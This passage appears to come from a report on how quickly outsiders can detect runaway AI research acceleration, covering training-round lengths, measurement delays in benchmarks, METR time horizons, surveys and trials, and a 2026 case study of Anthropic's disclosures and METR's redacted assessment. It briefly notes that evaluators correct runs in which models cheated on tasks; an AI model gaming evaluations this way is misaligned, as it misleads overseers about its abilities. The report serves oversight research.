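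The warning window falls in the phase when the growth rate is climbing. The climb slows towards the end of that phase, so a formula fitted to the early readings would predict 10x too soon. As with Ord's result on local measurements, nobody could foresee the slowdown from the early readings alone. Evidence about the shortest possible round would help, because it would indicate the growth rate at which the climb has to stop.

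### How long real rounds take

The longest improvement cycles in software involve pretraining. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training runs for leading language models had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a run started later could overtake them by using better algorithms and chips.

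The longest worthwhile training run gets shorter as progress speeds up. In the simplest version, the limit is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and chips. Epoch AI's estimates of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips give 8.6 months, which matches its median. In the central case, the stock of chips is fixed and software grows at 0.135 a month, so the limit starts at 7.4 months. It falls to 3.7 months when progress is 2 times as fast, and to about three weeks when it is 10 times as fast. On this reasoning, three-month runs would stop being worthwhile at about 2.5 times the starting speed, soon after the window opens. Companies would then have a strong reason to shorten their runs just when outsiders were relying on the delay.

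Post-training, which adjusts an existing model, can be much quicker. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a five-hour round at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using its Composer model, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the new version. In a comparison among users, the model's edits stayed in their code 2.3% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

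Those improvements are small, but at five hours a round, a gain of just 0.1% per round would compound to nearly sixfold in a year, slightly more than the central case's initial pace. Sustaining those gains would be difficult. Cursor's loop also depends on people, and it may slow down as the models improve. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback from users only every few hours.

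The quickest improvement cycles change only the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools. An agent can rewrite these in seconds, but Ord expects the improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

Chips are at the other extreme. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Nvidia updates its AI chips every year and introduces a new design every couple of years. The gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that performance per dollar barely rose through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate new spending. The largest data centres take about two years to build.

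| What the round improves | Length of one round | Rounds in the central case's 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Software around a model | From seconds | Very many |
| Post-training, at Cursor's speed | 5 hours | About 1,100 |
| Pretraining | About 3 months | 2 or 3 |
| Chip family | About 1 year | Less than 1 |
| Largest data centres | About 2 years | Less than 1 |

The larger the share of progress that requires the long rounds, the more they slow the whole process. If most gains can come from post-training and better tools, the continuous formula is a good approximation. If those gains run out quickly without a newly pretrained model, the pace depends on the three-month rounds.

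The generation time, from one model to another that it helped to design, may be several times as long as the gap between successive models, because companies can train several models at once. Anthropic's unreleased models from August, September and November, for example, came one or two months apart. But if pretraining for the September model began before the August model was ready, the August model can't have helped to plan it.

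### Whether retraining would block acceleration

A company that discovers a better way to train models may have to train a new one from scratch to benefit. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this would slow the acceleration without stopping it, because better algorithms can also shorten training. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model on the same chips in half the time.

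Davidson roughly estimates that software efficiency must double five times before research runs twice as fast. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger when acceleration would otherwise be fast. In the central case, research runs twice as fast after only 2.6 doublings (1 ÷ 0.39). Adding one for training brings the total to 3.6, which lengthens the window from 2x to 10x from 7.6 months to between 10 and 11.

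This assumes companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over the research. Davidson also modelled a sudden change, in which the first system able to do all AI research has just finished a long training run. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in that model.

| Doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
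|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Some of that delay comes from the assumption that, with retraining, half the compute goes to training and only the other half to research.

The delay from retraining also wouldn't add any warning time before progress reaches 10x. Davidson starts the model with software efficiency doubling about once a month, which he puts at roughly ten times the pace of early 2025. That already counts as runaway progress under the definition used for the warning window. Retraining would then limit how much faster progress gets, which could matter a great deal.

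Davidson concludes that a full software explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months if training runs still take three months when it begins. He makes an exception for large gains from post-training or from making models cheaper to run, since a company can use both without retraining. Cursor updates Composer in five-hour rounds, which shows that this exception matters, although the updates come from users' reactions rather than from Composer's own research.

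### Reporting generation times

Ord most wants companies to report, perhaps as a legal requirement, their generation times for pretraining and for post-training on tasks that a program can check. These reports could serve as a leading indicator. A company plans the length of a training run before starting it, so outsiders could learn that rounds were about to get shorter before the resulting models existed.

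Regulators would need to know how much each round achieved as well as the generation time. In the three-month example, the pace rises to 14x while the generation time stays the same, so a regulator who tracked only generation time would see nothing unusual.

The loop may also run through several companies. Burtsev shows that an industry can speed itself up even when no single company's feedback is strong enough, if improvements pass easily between companies. In one of his illustrative scenarios, three such companies share advances after a six-month delay. The generation time then includes the time one company takes to learn of another's advance and use it, and neither company's own report would include that delay.

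Ord also argues that progress can be dangerous without an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up stopped there, capability would follow the curve A(10t) instead of A(t). With a new model every three months, each would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before, leaving society little chance to learn from the failures of the systems in between. A company three months behind its rival would likewise be two and a half years behind at the old pace, which could let the leader pull away permanently. After the initial jump, measurements of acceleration would not reveal the danger, so an alarm would have to respond to the pace itself.

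## How long it takes to measure and report acceleration

AI progress could double in speed months before anyone outside the company knows, because someone has to collect enough data to see the change, test the models, analyse the results and publish them. The first worked example allowed four months for these steps. Some indicators are quicker, but the quickest are hard to interpret.

### The stages of delay

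The longest stage is usually the wait for new models. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a record on its Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 1.7 months. One surprisingly good model could be an outlier, so an analyst would probably want two or three before concluding that the trend had changed.

Each model then has to be tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR sets up access to the model, chooses the software that lets the model use tools, and launches six runs of each task, about 1,000 in total. The runs could finish in a day, but often the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

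After the analysis, the company may review the findings and remove confidential material before publication. This takes time, and it can also delay the response after publication, because readers who can't check the reasoning may wait for a second source before they act. When Anthropic redacted METR's November 2026 assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a summary by Globaia.

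A simple formula covers these stages:

lag = data points needed × time between models + processing time

Suppose an analyst needs three record-setting models after the pace has doubled, and processing takes 1.5 months. The lag is 3 × 1.7 + 1.5 = 6.6 months. In the central case, progress goes from 2x to 10x in 7.6 months, so the finding would come out one month before progress reached the runaway pace. With the same processing time, the four months in the first worked example would leave time for only one or two new models.

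If progress speeds up, companies may release models more often, which shortens the wait, but processing doesn't automatically get faster. With models arriving twice as often, the lag in the illustration would fall to about four months, and processing would take up more than a third of it. A company has an advantage because it can also test models it never releases.

### The main indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The metrics come from experiments on AI systems, staff surveys, records of daily work, and facts about the organisation such as its spending. It recommends using the metrics together because each has serious weaknesses. The table compares the indicators that companies and evaluators already use most.

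| Indicator | How often new figures could appear | Typical delay | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark index | With each tested model | 2 to 3 months for a sudden doubling of pace, in simulations | When the best models score near 100% on the available tests |
| Task time horizon | With each tested model | 13 to 77 days after release for eight recent models | Above about 16 hours |
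| Staff survey | Monthly or more often | Days or weeks | When staff can't judge how they would work without AI |
| Controlled trial | Once or twice a year | About 6 months | When people refuse to work without AI |
| AI's share of code | Daily | Almost none inside the company | Near 100% |

### Composite benchmark indices

A benchmark can tell two models apart only if they don't both score near 0% or near 100%. Models now improve so quickly that many benchmarks are useful for less than a year. An index avoids this problem by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores before it rates a model, and it recalculates the whole index as new results come in, so older models' scores can shift slightly. The last three models to set a record up to June 2026 each have a 90% interval five to six and a half points wide, which is about five months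 of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues tested how quickly such an index could reveal an acceleration. They generated artificial benchmark scores for models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, then looked for a break in the trend. With a realistic amount of noise, they found it within two to three months. Accelerations to 4x or 8x took almost as long to detect. Noise mattered much more. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

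The method also raises many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average. At the recent rate, only one or two record-setting models would come out in two or three months, which would provide little evidence of whether progress had accelerated.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's shorter account of the same work, acknowledges that a gradual acceleration would be harder to detect. The method fits one straight line before the break and another after it, so the second line shows the average pace since the break. In the central case, the average pace since full automation reaches 2x only when the current pace is 4.9x, just under two months before it reaches 10x. An analyst who placed the break later would notice the acceleration sooner but have fewer models to judge from.

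On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just below the 2x threshold for a detection. The paper came out 20 months after the break. Much of that delay occurred because nobody had looked for a break this way before, so researchers would probably find a similar change sooner now.

The date and size of the change are uncertain even in hindsight. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses data up to December 2025 and also puts the break in April 2024, but with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3x to 3.1x. If those were pace multiples in the central case, 1.3x would leave 12.7 months before 10x, and 3.1x would leave 4.2 months.

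Even with more data, it is unclear what kind of acceleration occurred. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible curves, from a steady trend to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. Three of the four capability measures show a clear speed-up. Separate straight lines for older models and for reasoning models fit those three measures best, but several accelerating curves also fit well. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. Progress on harder-to-check parts of research, such as choosing a promising idea, may not have sped up as much.

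### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR has no fixed schedule for publishing these figures and skips some models. For eight models released between November 2025 and March 2026, the delay from release to publication ranged from 13 to 77 days, with a median of about a month, based on Epoch AI's release dates and METR's update log. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, and that figure appeared at about the same time as the model. Early access can therefore remove most of the delay.

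It takes longer to establish a trend. METR's original report, from March 2025, suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. *Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on *METR Time Horizons*, treats METR's update ten months later, in January 2026, as the confirmation. It estimates that time horizons had been doubling every three and a half months, down from seven on the old trend. Readers still disagreed about the newest models. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had jumped ahead when time horizons were measured at a 50% success rate, but was on the existing trend line at 80%.

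In May 2026, METR added a notice that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview had just reached that range. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The measure can't reliably distinguish a 20-hour time horizon from a 200-hour one, so it can't reveal an acceleration in that range.

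METR could add longer tasks, but it normally pays experts to do each task first to see how long it takes, and a 160-hour task would take someone four working weeks. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, raising the ceiling from 16 to 160 hours would keep the measure useful for only about another year, or less if progress speeds up. A comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests cheaper methods, such as having AI systems estimate how difficult tasks are. It adds that METR might be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive even if it can't tell whether a time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

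The results also depend heavily on the kind of task. METR (2026) notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software work. It also says there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best, because the measurements aren't that precise.

### Staff surveys

A company could survey its researchers every month on how much AI speeds them up and have the answers within days, without waiting for new models. But it's hard to know how much to trust the answers. METR criticised Anthropic's survey partly for the level of detail in its questions.

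Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe two opposing biases. People may overestimate a tool's benefit because it is new, then underestimate it once they are used to it and expect more. Underestimation is more dangerous for an early warning, because survey answers could stay flat while AI was speeding up research. Researchers may also stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. If research were fully automated, staff would have no recent experience of doing it by hand to compare with.

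### Controlled trials of productivity

METR tried to measure the effect of AI tools directly. Between February and June 2025, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They felt that it made them faster, so a survey of them would have got even the direction of the effect wrong. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described the trial's method as promising for early warning.

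A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That makes them about 1.2 times as fast, with a range from 0.9 to 1.6. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time.

METR considers these results unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

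The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. This bias gets worse as AI gets better, so the method is least reliable when the speed-up is large. The method is also slow. The second trial took about six months, which is most of the 7.6 months between 2x and 10x in the central case, and its result was inconclusive.

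METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. If METR chose the tasks, developers couldn't hold back those they wanted to do with AI, but the tasks would be less like their normal work. Even a perfect trial would only measure how much faster people write software, and AI progress as a whole would speed up by less than that.

### AI's share of the work

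A company can calculate AI's share of its code every day from records it already keeps. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that this share was only a few per cent at Anthropic in January 2025. Its later rise past 80% was an early sign of automation, but the share can't rise much further. Automating the last few tasks brings most of the speed-up, so a measurement error of a few percentage points when the share is near 100% could hide most of the acceleration.

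A discussion of Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's figures explains why progress may not speed up as much as code output. When code takes little effort to write, a company can test more ideas, but it may find good ones only about as often as before. The share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision is a more relevant measure and has more room to rise, but someone has to decide what counts as high-level supervision.

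### Measurements that companies keep private

Companies have the most reason to hide some of the measurements that would be most useful to outsiders. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect companies to publish good benchmark results because such results attract customers and staff. The researchers consider information about how much AI takes part in major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, much more sensitive because it would expose a company's strategy.

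They suggest that governments collect such figures confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies but could hide an acceleration at one of them. If one of five equally large companies reached 5x while the others stayed at 1x, the average would be 1.8x, too low to set off a 2x alarm.

Their most direct measure of the pace is the yearly gain in software efficiency. This averages over twelve months, so in the central case, one year after full automation, it would show a pace of 1.6x when the current pace was already 2.7x. Measuring the gain over three months would be more up to date but noisier.

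Changes in staff numbers could come even later. Before full automation, AI may make the remaining human work more valuable, so a company might keep hiring. Toner and colleagues add that AI could push people out of the research before the company changes whom it hires and fires. They consider benchmarks better leading indicators, because AI must be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. But as of their January 2026 report, they knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting research directions. AI might make little visible progress on these hardest tasks until shortly before full automation.

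After a measurement is published, people still have to decide what to do about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports several measures of automation but has not said what values would trigger limits. It also objects that Chan, Padarath and colleagues give no clear point at which automation becomes excessive. If people start debating these thresholds only after a worrying figure comes out, the debate adds to the delay.

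### Reporting on fixed dates

A quarterly report covers three months of work, but at 10x speed those months contain as much progress as two and a half years at the earlier pace. The table shows the central case for a company that reports every three months, starting from full automation, and takes a month and a half to publish each report.

| Months covered | Average pace reported | Earlier progress covered | Actual pace at publication |
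|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.1x | 3.3 months | 1.3x |
| 3 to 6 | 1.3x | 3.9 months | 1.7x |
| 6 to 9 | 1.7x | 5.0 months | 2.2x |
| 9 to 12 | 2.3x | 6.8 months | 3.5x |
| 12 to 15 | 3.5x | 10.6 months | 7.6x |

The first report with an average above 2x comes out at month 13.5, four months after the pace reached 2x and 3.6 months before it reaches 10x. The next report comes out less than three weeks before 10x, and gives a pace less than half the actual pace at that point.

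A company could instead report each time AI advances by as much as it used to in three months. If progress became ten times faster, a report would be due every nine days. METR's tests alone can take longer than that, so this would work only if the company automated most of the measurement beforehand.

### Waiting for confirmation

Some thresholds are met only if a fast pace lasts for a while. OpenAI's fivefold threshold for self-improving AI, for example, required several months at that pace. In the central case, progress reaches 5x only 1.9 months before 10x, so a test that required three months at 5x or more would finish more than a month too late to warn of 10x progress. By then, the equation gives a pace of about 24x, though it is least believable at such speeds.

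The same three-month wait would leave time before 10x if it began at a lower threshold. Starting at 2x would leave 4.6 months, and starting at 3x would leave 1.4 months. Starting above about 3.9x would leave none. Slower acceleration would leave more time. With an acceleration exponent of 0.1, 6.7 months pass between 5x and 10x, so even a test started at 5x would finish with almost four months left.

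Confirmation reduces false alarms, which matters when a method raises them 38% of the time. But an evaluator can also reduce them by checking a different indicator at the same time. If two methods each had a 38% chance of a false alarm and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong only 14% of the time. Two benchmark indices would both be wrong more often than that, because they share many weaknesses. A benchmark index combined with internal records of how much computation a given level of performance requires would come closer to 14%.

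## What was measured inside AI companies in 2026 and when outsiders learned it

For one company, Anthropic, the public record for 2026 is detailed enough to measure these delays in days. Anthropic published signs of acceleration throughout the year. But its models may already have crossed the company's own warning threshold by 15 July, and the public didn't learn how close they had come until 5 November, 113 days later.

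### A reassuring report in February

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. The staff survey had the weaknesses already described, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

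METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 after the model's release and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. So part of the reassurance came from releasing the model and waiting a few months. That gets harder as progress speeds up, because a company may have moved on to a much stronger model before the evidence about the last one arrives.

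The February report also relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, so Anthropic was already watching for those signs early in the year.

### What Anthropic published over the summer

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made public a large set of internal measurements.

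| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code each engineer adds per day | 1x in 2024 | 8x in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended programming tasks | 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| How much Claude speeds up a small training program | about 3x in May 2025 | about 52x in April 2026 |
| How often Claude picks a better next step than a researcher who took a wrong turn | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 |

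All of these rose quickly, but none is a pace multiple. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it found that human code review had become a new bottleneck. The 52x figure depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, though a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x on the same task.

The last row covers research judgement, which may be among the last things AI automates. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision had sent the work in the wrong direction. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's decision only about 20% of the time.

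Anthropic also described an experiment in which Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

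The second risk report followed in August. In September, Anthropic publicly reported that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August.

That last figure is probably the most useful leading indicator of the year. The public learned the August figure after about a month and the March figure after six. Someone who had seen 1% in March and a few per cent in May could have projected the rise. The two published points still allow a rough projection. The ratio of work AI did this way to all other work roughly doubled each month. If that continued, the share of work AI did this way would pass half around the start of October and 90% around the new year. This projection is uncertain because it relies on only two points and the remaining tasks are probably harder.

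### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

The main evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for the data analysis.

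METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which Brinsa considers one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Even a model that the company never releases can help build its successor from that day on.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team agreed. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

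The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. METR fitted one line to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after it, and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

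The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the analysis treats task difficulty, and most versions of the analysis fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

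These differences greatly affect how much warning there would be. The table converts each estimate into a pace of software progress, assuming that compute kept growing as before and that half of earlier progress came from software. It also shows how long it would take to get from that pace to 10x in the central case.

| Estimate | Overall pace | Software pace | Months until 10x in the central case |
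|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1x | 1.2x | 13.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4x | 1.8x | 8.7 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5x | 2.0x | 7.6 |
| Main estimate | 1.9x | 2.8x | 4.9 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8x | 4.6x | 2.2 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9x | 4.8x | 2.1 |

The last column shows that after 11 weeks of work with internal data, the answer was still uncertain by a factor of more than six. The column isn't a forecast for Anthropic, because the central case begins at full automation and people at Anthropic still did much of the research.

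The 1.9x is also an average over the year since the break. The pace in October 2026 would be 2.8x if it had climbed steadily from 1x, but 1.9x if it had jumped in late 2025 and then stayed level. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

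A company can also speed up by hiring people or adding chips, but neither would mean that AI research was accelerating itself. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

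If the pace was 2x and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2x. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double.

This arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement about Anthropic's threshold. Crossing it requires a pace twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and also twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. A pace of twice the earlier rate would meet the first condition but, if the 80% figure is right, not the second. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded the day after publication that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her summary of the policy includes the first condition but not the second.

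METR did not find AI systems improving themselves unaided. The systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more of them.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights METR's further finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent more acceleration over the next year. This may matter more than the 2x pace for the length of the warning window, because a pace that stays at 2x never becomes runaway.

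METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This left a gap in the measurements, because a company can speed up its progress without buying more chips by moving some from safety work to making models more capable.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence but not what that evidence was.

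An outsider would need those inputs to estimate the time left. Estimates of algorithmic progress would show how fast software efficiency is growing. Details of the bottlenecks would help show whether the acceleration exponent is above zero, and forecasts would show what Anthropic expects. From the published figures, an outsider can roughly estimate the current pace but can say little about whether it will keep rising.

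Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same argument and added that the details were commercially sensitive, though he agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument has some force, because if publishing a method for faster research led every company to adopt it, the report would shorten the warning time it was meant to measure. It is a much weaker reason for withholding a single number, such as the yearly gain in software efficiency, because competitors could use it to judge Anthropic's speed but not to copy its methods.

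Even full publication would have left some questions open, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. But other experts could have proposed their own interpretations. Instead, readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in its own words. They also have to trust its independence, since METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

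### The 113 days

On the same day, METR published its review of the August risk report. The report's public version described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version expressed less certainty, although Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", since one of the private indicators implied 1.97. METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the early-warning threshold, but most relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

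From 15 July to 5 November is 113 days, which divide as follows:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From 15 July to the start of METR's work on 12 August | 28 |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 78 |
| From the end of that work to publication | 7 |
| Total | 113 |

METR published within a week of finishing its investigation, so the investigation accounted for most of the delay. But it covered much more than the July models. The 1.97 came from figures already in Anthropic's private report, so Anthropic could have published it in August, within a few weeks of 15 July. METR would then have spent its 78 days checking a number that was already public. The reporting lag in this case therefore depended largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose.

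The 113-day delay is 3.7 months, close to the four months that the first worked example allowed for measuring and reporting. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. In the central case, if the pace were 2x at the start of a 113-day delay, it would rise to 3.3x by the end, and about half of the window would be gone.

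The delay could also be longer than 113 days, because 15 July is only the date of the models that METR reviewed. The index turned upwards in October 2025, more than a year before the assessment came out. If AI was already causing part of that rise, the first detectable sign came before July. METR's evidence suggests that AI's share grew over the year but isn't enough to identify the month in which AI became the main cause.

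### Anthropic's declaration

A company planning to sell shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks. Anthropic did this in the autumn of 2026, and disclosed more about acceleration than it had in its risk reports. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. In the amended version of 2 November, it added that this had already happened. Zinner traced the changes between the versions.

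The admission shows that detection can lag even inside a company. Anthropic had internal scores, records of AI use and staff who worked with the newest models every day, and it still missed an acceleration while it was under way.

Anthropic declared on 10 November that, based on expected progress, it had met the threshold. This was five days after METR's publication and 118 days after 15 July. In the same filing, Anthropic removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only those pages would have missed the declaration.

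A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is compatible with the later statement, which is about future models.

Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell whether the declaration came early or late. If the doubling had not yet happened on 10 November, Anthropic gave its warning in advance, as a leading trigger is meant to do, but if the July models had already crossed the threshold, the warning was almost four months late. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Its forecasts were among the things it had asked METR to leave out.

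### What outsiders could see for themselves

People outside Anthropic had some evidence of their own, but it could be interpreted in more than one way. In June, Anthropic had pointed out that the length of tasks AI could complete on METR's public tests was doubling every four months instead of every seven. That is 1.75 times the earlier pace, already close to the November figure. But the newest models were then reaching the limit of what those tests could measure.

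Mowshowitz observes that the scores of public models alone were consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The scores no longer fit that pattern after METR added the unreleased models. The published estimates of the speed-up also rose. Anthropic estimated it at 1.5x or more in its late-September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7x in the documentation for a Haiku model. Including further internal models raised the figure to 1.9x. The company already had an indicator that implied 1.97x for July, although it measured something different from the index.

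Revenue was another public sign. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 its annualized growth was 8-fold. This apparent acceleration could happen without any company growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total rose.

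Public testing was also becoming less informative. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### What forecasters had expected

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x over the old pace for 2026, far below the measured speed-up of about 2x. The top of his range could still be right, because 1.3x was the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it.

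*METR Time Horizons*, the forum post on the tenfold yearly growth in task length, gave a later date for this doubling. Its footnotes suggest that the models of early 2028 would make companies' research about twice as fast. If the two figures describe the same thing, the doubling came more than a year earlier than projected.

Perhaps the most telling case is a forecast that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised on 16 August, after the July models existed, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had just adopted a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up to get the gain, estimates how quickly this gain doubles, and extends the trend until a company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI. The predicted dates moved only slightly earlier. METR had been at Anthropic for four days by then, and the 1.97 would not be public for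 almost three months.

This suggests that the missing information mattered, although it can't explain everything. Mowshowitz argues that people at the companies had been saying all year that research was speeding up, and finds it strange that METR's result surprised so many, including people at METR. On this view, the public had a usable warning well before November and gave it too little weight. The 1.5x figure was in print by September, which gives this view some support. But the companies had commercial reasons to describe their technology as powerful, so outsiders could reasonably wait for independent confirmation. An independent check in August could have saved weeks of waiting.

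### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

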